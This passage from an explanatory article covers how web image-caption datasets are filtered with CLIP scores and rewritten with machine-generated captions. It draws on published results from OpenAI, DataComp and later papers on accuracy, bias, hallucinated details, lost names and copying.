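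A perfect classifier would identify exactly which pictures the filter had removed, so every surviving picture would get the same weight, about 0.95, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could detect that pictures of women in general had become rarer but not which ones were missing.

After reweighting, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values, and the generator behaved much more like the unfiltered version on the prompts that had shown the problem. Reweighting restores how often women appear by using the pictures of women that the filter kept, so it can't bring back harmless pictures that the filter removed by mistake. OpenAI also did not intend it to correct biases in the original data. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next generator, OpenAI made the filters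 less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### One CLIP model choosing the next one's data

LAION and DataComp both used OpenAI's CLIP to select pairs, and other developers have trained new CLIP models on those pairs. Gaps in what OpenAI's model learned can therefore carry over to the new models. If its training data had few correct captions for some regional dish, it will give a low score to an accurate pair showing that dish. The filter drops the pair, the next model trains on even fewer examples, and a developer who uses that model to filter a new crawl may lose more of them. Hong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's CLIP may in effect be selecting data like its own training set. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's unpublished pairs.

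The audit's pass rates support the first link in the chain. There is less evidence that the effect grows with each generation of models, although the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B scored pictures of single printed words higher than OpenAI's CLIP model did. It is also doubtful that each generation would make a better filter than the last, since Fang and colleagues found no connection between a model's accuracy and its value as a filter.

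A filter can be trained without OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues trained one from scratch on about 30 million pairs from CC-3M, CC-12M and a set of Shutterstock pictures. A model trained on the pairs the filter selected from the 128 million pool reached 30.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% for pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP. But some of the filter's training data came from a stock-photo agency, so it probably has biases of its own. T-MARS hides printed text before scoring a pair, which corrects one known fault, but it still relies on CLIP for the score.

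### Who decides what counts as quality

Filtering can make models more accurate. With the same computation, a model trained on a well-chosen tenth of CommonPool beats one trained on all of it by almost seven points on ImageNet, and it also does better on average across 38 tests. Filtering can also reduce the computation needed to train a good model. A mid-sized model trained on DataComp-1B was slightly more accurate than a much larger one trained on LAION-2B that used nine times the computation. Filters also remove some harmful material, as the explicit captions and OpenAI's experiment show.

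Hong and colleagues object that developers speak of "quality" as a property of the data, when in practice it means whatever raises scores on a chosen set of tests. They don't dispute the accuracy figures. DataComp's tests mostly measure object recognition and how well it holds up on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, so a filter could remove every caption in Swahili without lowering those scores much.

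DataComp's fairness tests show problems that its main score can miss. Gadre and colleagues had two of their best models label portraits, with crime-related phrases among the possible labels. In one test, the model trained on the combined filter's selection gave a crime label to 4.4% of the Black faces and 24.3% of the White ones. A second model, trained on CLIP-filtered pairs and data from four outside collections, gave one to 18.4% of the Black faces and 35.3% of the Southeast Asian ones. The second model's rate was higher for five of the seven groups. On the largest pool, which both models used, adding outside data to CLIP-filtered pairs had raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.2 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have added it. The two models also used different filters, and the team reports no such test for a model trained on the unfiltered pool, so the comparison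 doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

Gadre and colleagues advise against using CommonPool for any software that makes decisions about people, and call for broader tests. Hong and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a filter also report whom it excludes, and suggest extending Fang and colleagues' approach to judge filters by the bias of the models trained on the filtered data. Shechter and Carmon's method could be used to try this directly, because its scoring model can learn from any labelled collection. A developer could replace ImageNet with photographs of household objects from many countries and see which pairs the method then keeps.

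## Replacing web captions with machine-written ones

A filter that discards a bad caption also discards its picture, even if the picture would have been useful. DataComp's filters dropped between 70% and 90% of the pool. Developers can instead keep the picture and have a captioning model write new text for it, a method called recaptioning.

### From a shop's slogan to a description

OpenAI described its method in 2023, when it released the image generator DALL-E 3. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, gives the example of a photograph of a white bathtub with the alt text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", which doesn't mention a bathtub.

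A captioning model is a language model with an extra input. It predicts a caption one token at a time, from the tokens so far and from a vector that represents the picture. OpenAI used a vector from CLIP. If $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the caption's tokens and $F(x)$ is the vector for picture $x$, training maximises

$$\sum_j \log P\bigl(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}, F(x)\bigr)$$

The team first trained the captioner on pictures with their existing captions, and it learned to leave out details as those captions do. They then trained it further on a small set of captions that describe only a picture's main subject. For one photograph, this version wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". For a second version, they used captions that also cover the background, the style, the colours and any printed text. It wrote 75 words about the same photograph, mentioning three pendant lights, a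 large window and a potted plant.

The last choice is the mixing ratio, the fixed probability that training uses the machine-written caption instead of the web caption each time a picture comes up. DALL-E 3 used 95% machine-written captions, so the bathtub picture would appear with its slogan about once in 20 times. The rest of the time, the generator would learn to remove noise from the picture using a caption that names the lamps, the window and the plant. From the slogan alone, it could learn only to associate the shop's name with bathrooms.

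### The first comparisons

In the same year, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues tested machine captions for training CLIP in *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning*. They used BLIP2, an openly available captioning model, to caption the images in DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs, then trained the same CLIP design on different combinations of captions.

| Captions used in training | ImageNet accuracy |
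|---|---|
| Web captions, all pairs | 17.6% |
| Web captions, top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% |
| Machine captions, all pictures | 28.1% |
| Web captions for the top 30%, machine captions for the others that pass the same CLIP threshold | 31.7% |

Replacing every caption worked slightly better than discarding 70% of the pairs. The mixture did best, two points ahead of the combined filter that had led DataComp's own comparison on this pool. The team explains the result by how well the captions fit their pictures and how varied they are. Machine captions fit better, with an average CLIP score of 0.251 against 0.208 for web captions, but they are less varied, measured by the number of distinct three-word sequences in a sample. The mixture kept the good web captions, with their variety, and added pictures that the filter would have dropped.

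The choice of captioning model mattered as much as the choice to recaption. Nguyen and colleagues compared BLIP2 and CoCa, each with and without further training on COCO's short human-written captions.

| Captioning model | Distinct three-word sequences in a million captions | ImageNet accuracy | Matching photographs with captions (Flickr30k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
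| BLIP2, further trained on COCO | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| CoCa | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, further trained on COCO | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

Further training on COCO made the captions more like the ones people write and raised BLIP2's score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7. It also made the captions more alike, and CLIP models trained on them were worse at recognising objects. These models were better at matching photographs with captions, probably because the Flickr30k test uses the same kind of short, literal sentence as COCO.

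Mixing machine-written captions with web captions helped object recognition less as the pool grew. The best mixture beat the best filter on web captions by 2.5 points on ImageNet with 400 million pairs, and by 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that machine-written captions add few new phrases as the pool grows, while web captions keep adding them. The gains in matching photographs with captions stayed large at every size.

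For image generators, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical diffusion models on the same pictures, using web captions alone, 95% short machine captions or 95% long machine captions. Each model then drew 50,000 pictures from held-out captions, and the team measured how well the pictures matched those captions using average CLIP scores, multiplied by 100. With web captions as prompts, the scores were roughly 26 to 27, and both models trained mostly on machine captions were slightly ahead. Their lead was much larger with long machine captions as prompts, where scores were roughly 31 to 33.5. This second test favours the model trained on long captions, because the same captioner wrote the prompts and that model's training captions.

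Betker and colleagues also compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long machine captions. The 65% model fell so far behind that they dropped it midway. The CLIP scores of the other three rose with the share of machine captions, but were all within about 0.7 of one another. The team concludes that machine captions have "no downside", but CLIP scores can't establish that. The score measures how well pictures fit their captions on average, so a generator could lose thousands of rare names without lowering it much.

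Other developers kept far more web text. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 3 on an even mix of web and machine-written captions, out of concern that a captioning model may not recognize some of the things in the pictures.

### What developers do now

*OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compares original and machine-written captions for training image encoders. Its encoder learns by captioning. It turns a picture into a set of vectors, and a second network has to write the picture's caption from a random third of them. The team trained encoders on DataComp-1B with three sets of captions. The first was the original alt text. The second, Recap-DataComp-1B, came from a captioner built on the language model Llama 3, which described every picture without using its alt text. For the third, the captioner received both the picture and its alt text. To test the encoders, the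 team connected each one to a language model that answers questions about pictures.

| Training captions | Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | Reading text (OCRBench) | General questions (SEED) | Science questions (ScienceQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web captions | 51.8 | 238 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Written from the picture | 56.9 | 291 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Written from the picture and its alt text | 56.5 | 303 | 67.8 | 74.7 |

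Web captions did worst on everything except the science questions, where all three kinds of caption scored within a point of one another. Giving the captioner the alt text made little difference overall, adding 12 points on OCRBench and lowering the TextVQA score by 0.4. Liu and colleagues still chose the captions written with alt text for their final models, partly because alt text adds knowledge that a picture doesn't show. The 0.2-point gain on science questions is too small to confirm this. The comparison may exaggerate how bad web captions are for other kinds of model, such as CLIP, which only has to pick the right caption out of a batch. The models tested here had to predict captions word by word, and a shop's name is nearly impossible to predict from a photograph of sunglasses.

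Training on both original and machine-written captions seems to help models that match pictures with text. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) compared ten caption recipes on 500,000 pictures from CC-3M. One model wrote new captions and a paragraph for each picture, and another scored the paragraphs from 0 to 10 for accuracy and sent back any that scored below 5. The team then trained only the text encoder of a pretrained BLIP model, keeping its image encoder frozen. The model found the right caption for 54.0% of Flickr30k's photographs after training on the original captions, 53.0% after training on the paragraphs alone, and 56.6% after training on both. On DOCCI's long descriptions, training on both raised the share of right matches from 49.5% to 66.1%, while training on one short machine caption per picture lowered it to 18.6%. Every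 recipe made the model worse than before the extra training at finding a photograph from a short caption.

Company reports show a similar spread of choices. Kuaishou keeps only high-scoring web captions and recaptions its other pictures with models including GPT-4o and Gemini. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* gives a CLIP score of 0.9 as an example of the threshold, so Kuaishou must use a different scale from LAION's. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report*, which describes Alibaba's generator, mentions large-scale recaptioning in Chinese and English but doesn't give a mixing ratio. Liu and colleagues report that AIMv2, an image encoder from Apple, uses a mixture of about 67% original captions and 33% machine-written ones.

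Zhao and colleagues replaced every web caption in the training data for Huawei's FineViT. They assigned each picture at random to one of three captioning models, then removed empty and repetitive results, which left 1.56 billion pairs. FineViT found the right photograph for a COCO caption 60.7% of the time, against 56.1% for the largest SigLIP2 model in their comparison. On ImageNet it scored slightly lower, at 84.2% against 85.0%. As in the 2023 experiments, the gain was more in matching pictures with descriptions than in naming objects. Captions can't account for the whole difference, because the two models also differ in design. FineViT's text encoder also started from SigLIP2's, which had been trained on web text.

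In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also avoid web captions, in their case to train an image generator. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on public pictures, nearly all with captions from Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. It performs about as well as leading open models several times its size. In tests with five captioning models, the choice of captioner substantially affected how well the generator followed prompts.

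Recaptioning takes a lot of computing time, so developers usually filter first. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 GPU hours to build MONET's 104 million pairs, and 79% of that time went to captioning, or nearly five seconds per picture. At the same rate, recaptioning LAION-2B-en would take about three million GPU hours.

### Invented details

A captioning model can write a fluent sentence about something that isn't in the picture. Aubin and colleagues print four machine captions for a textbook diagram of a plant. The diagram's web caption, "31.3 A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves", is dull but correct. One model listed "intermodal cell" as a label in the diagram, apparently a misreading of "internode", the stretch of stem between two leaves. Another wrote that a root hair cell is not the same as an epidermal cell, although root hairs grow from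 epidermal cells.

A captioner's errors pass into the image models trained on its captions. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner made up species names for drawings of flowers, even when the right name was printed in the drawing. DALL-E 3 then had trouble drawing a flower from its scientific name, such as *Arum dioscoridis*. The captioner was also unreliable about the relative positions of objects, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable when a prompt contained "to the left of" or "underneath".

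A captioner is likely to repeat the same errors. For example, it may call every unfamiliar white lily by the name of the most common species, whereas web captions for lilies are wrong in many different ways, and some are right.

Careful instructions improve machine-written captions. *BioCAP* (2025) describes an image model for identifying species. When the team told a captioner only to describe each picture briefly, the captions contained errors and the trained model did worse. The team attributes this to the lack of emphasis on traits that distinguish species. A developer with one subject can write instructions that emphasize the right traits, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a billion pictures of all kinds of subjects.

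### Lost names and places

The Getty caption for a photo of Barack Obama and François Hollande gives their names, the White House lawn and the date. A captioning model that works from the picture alone might write "two men in dark suits walk across a lawn past a line of soldiers". That sentence is accurate, but an image generator trained on it can't learn what Hollande looks like.

Nguyen and colleagues' results give some evidence that machine-written captions lose specific names. They compared two CLIP models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on filtered web captions and the other on filtered BLIP2 captions. The BLIP2-caption model did better on 23 of 38 tests and scored 2.8 points higher on average. But it was 9.7 points worse at identifying car makes and models, 8.9 worse at naming dishes and 4.9 worse at identifying cat and dog breeds. A shop or an enthusiast might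 caption a photograph "1993 Volvo 240", while BLIP2 would probably write "a blue car parked on a street". Missing names can't be the whole explanation, since the BLIP2-caption model was also 11 points worse on a test with ordinary objects such as chairs and buses, and about as accurate as the other model on aircraft types.

A captioning model can only name what it recognises. A newer model can recognise Obama or a Volvo and may name them in the caption. But it is most likely to recognise people and things that appear often on the web, so the names that only the web caption can supply are the rare ones.

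### Captions that all sound alike

Machine-written captions tend to have similar length, punctuation and word order. Betker and colleagues compare this to training an image generator on captions that all start with a space, which would make it fail on prompts without one. They kept 5% web captions in DALL-E 3's training data so that the model would also learn from text people wrote.

Models can even use a structure that captions share as a shortcut. Long captions, whether people or programs wrote them, usually begin with a sentence that sums up the picture. Lavoie and colleagues tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on 1.2 million long machine-generated captions so that it could use longer texts. Its accuracy at finding the right photograph from DOCCI's descriptions fell by 17.1 points when they deleted the first sentence and by 9.7 when they only swapped it with the fourth.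 The model had learned to rely on the opening and neglect the details it was supposed to learn from the long captions. Lavoie and colleagues reduced the problem by deleting the summary sentence in training and picking other sentences at random.

Repetition can also occur within a single caption. According to *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a captioner trained on Facebook and Instagram videos produced repetitive phrasing in about 3% of its captions. Compared with users' own captions, the machine captions improved retrieval but lowered accuracy at classifying videos. The team suspected that the repetition lowered accuracy, and removed it by having a small language model rewrite each caption in under thirty words. The machine captions may also have lowered accuracy by leaving out information, since users often name the activity in a video.

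Many developers now use several captioning models so that no single style dominates. Aubin and colleagues tested this by recaptioning ImageNet with four captioners, then training one generator on each set of captions and a fifth on a mixture. They drew the test prompts equally from all four captioners. The generator trained on the mixture matched its pictures to the prompts best, but it had the worst FID, a measure of distance from real pictures, at 8.0. The generator trained only on ShareGPT4V's wordy captions had the best, at 5.2. Mixing captioners therefore seems to help a generator follow more kinds of prompt, but also to make its pictures resemble real ones somewhat less.

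Several captioners may also share the same faults, since most of them learned from similar data. BLIP2 trained on web pairs that included LAION-400M, and CoCa on LAION-2B, so both learned from the kind of web captions they now replace. Nguyen and colleagues warn that machine captions can carry their captioner's biases into the next model and amplify them.

### Generators that need long prompts

A generator trained on long captions is suited to long prompts, but people tend to type short ones. Zeng and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet. They had the captioner write both a long and a short caption for each picture, and trained generators on different mixtures of the two. They scored the generators with GenEval, which uses short prompts and checks whether the pictures show the right objects, with the right colours, numbers and positions. A perfect score is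 1.

| Share of long captions in training | Short prompts as written | Prompts lengthened by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on short prompts, though the 0.73 shows it could draw them. Repeating a short prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49 without adding any information, so much of the problem is length itself. The best solution in the table is to train on long captions and have a second model lengthen each prompt. A machine wrote both kinds of caption, so the experiment doesn't show whether short web captions would have helped.

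OpenAI had used GPT-4 to lengthen prompts for DALL-E 3 in the same way. This raised the share of correct pictures on DrawBench, a set of test prompts, from 70.4% to 81.0%. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that recent generators also produce more varied and realistic pictures from detailed captions than from an object's name alone.

The second model, a language model, has to add the details that the user left out. In an example from OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4, "a man holding a sword" becomes "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. If a user types "a sailor", the language model may specify whether the sailor is a man or a woman, and the generator then draws what the longer prompt describes. A developer who wants to measure bias in such a system has to test the two models together.

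### Watermarks, bias and copying

New captions change which words go with a picture, but they don't change the pictures. If $p(c)$ is the share of training examples with caption $c$, then

$$\sum_c p(c)\,p(x \mid c) = p(x)$$

If an image generator has learned its training data perfectly, uses no guidance, and receives prompts in the same proportions as its training captions, it will produce the same mix of pictures as its training data, whatever the captions contain. If half of the training pictures have a watermark, half of its output will too. Recaptioning can change which prompts produce watermarks, but not the overall share of images that have them.

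A captioner that misses some watermarks can still be useful. Suppose half of the pictures have a watermark and the captioner mentions it in 80% of those, but never mentions one that isn't there. Then 10% of all pictures are watermarked without a mention and 50% are clean, so one in six captions without a mention belongs to a watermarked picture. A generator trained on these captions would draw a watermark about 17% of the time, instead of 50%, when the prompt doesn't mention one. If the captioner never mentions watermarks, the generator would still draw them half the time overall, although they may lose their link with phrases such as "vector art" if the new captions don't use them. Instead of relying on captions, Aubin and colleagues removed 3.4 million pictures that detectors flagged as watermarked, and 2.4 million more from stock-photo sites and other blocked domains.

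Recaptioning doesn't change the mix of people in the pictures either. After recaptioning the pictures in MONET, Aubin and colleagues had a model label a random sample of about 5 million. European and North American settings dominated, and the lightest and darkest skin tones were rare. New captions could still weaken the link between a word and a kind of picture, such as "Latina" and pornography, but Friedrich and colleagues' experiment with unsafe training pictures didn't vary the captions, so it can't confirm this.

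Machine-written captions could increase or reduce copying. In Somepalli and colleagues' tests, giving each picture one detailed caption led to the most copying, while varied captions reduced it. Zeng and colleagues wrote five captions for each picture in several of their datasets, which should help. But they also cut ImageNet-22K from 13.7 million pictures to 400,000 with little loss on their benchmarks, particularly with five captions each. With the smaller set, the generator sees each picture about 640 times during training. The benchmarks measure whether pictures match their prompts, so they wouldn't reveal whether the generator had started to copy.

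### The case for keeping some web captions

The strongest results for all-machine captions come from tests that don't need rare names. GenEval's prompts name common objects, and matching tests such as COCO's use plain descriptions, so a developer could discard every web caption and see scores rise even as the model lost the names of thousands of people, places and products. Nguyen and colleagues' car and food results point to this risk, and their best model was trained on a mixture of web and machine-written captions. On photographs with short captions, Ghazanfari and colleagues also got their best results from a mixture.

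A developer can keep the information in web captions in two ways. One is to use the web captions in some of the training steps, as OpenAI did in 5% of them. A name that occurs in 200 captions would then appear about ten times per pass through the data, which may be too few for a generator to learn it. The other is to give the captioner both the picture and its alt text, as Liu and colleagues did, so that the new caption can include both the name and a description. The captioner may also copy mistakes from the alt text. For example, if the alt text calls the astronaut Eileen Collins a housewife, the new caption may do so too.

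Choosing which web captions to keep brings back the problems of filtering. Kuaishou keeps those with the highest CLIP scores, which probably favours parrot captions and loses many of the rare names that are the main reason to keep web text.
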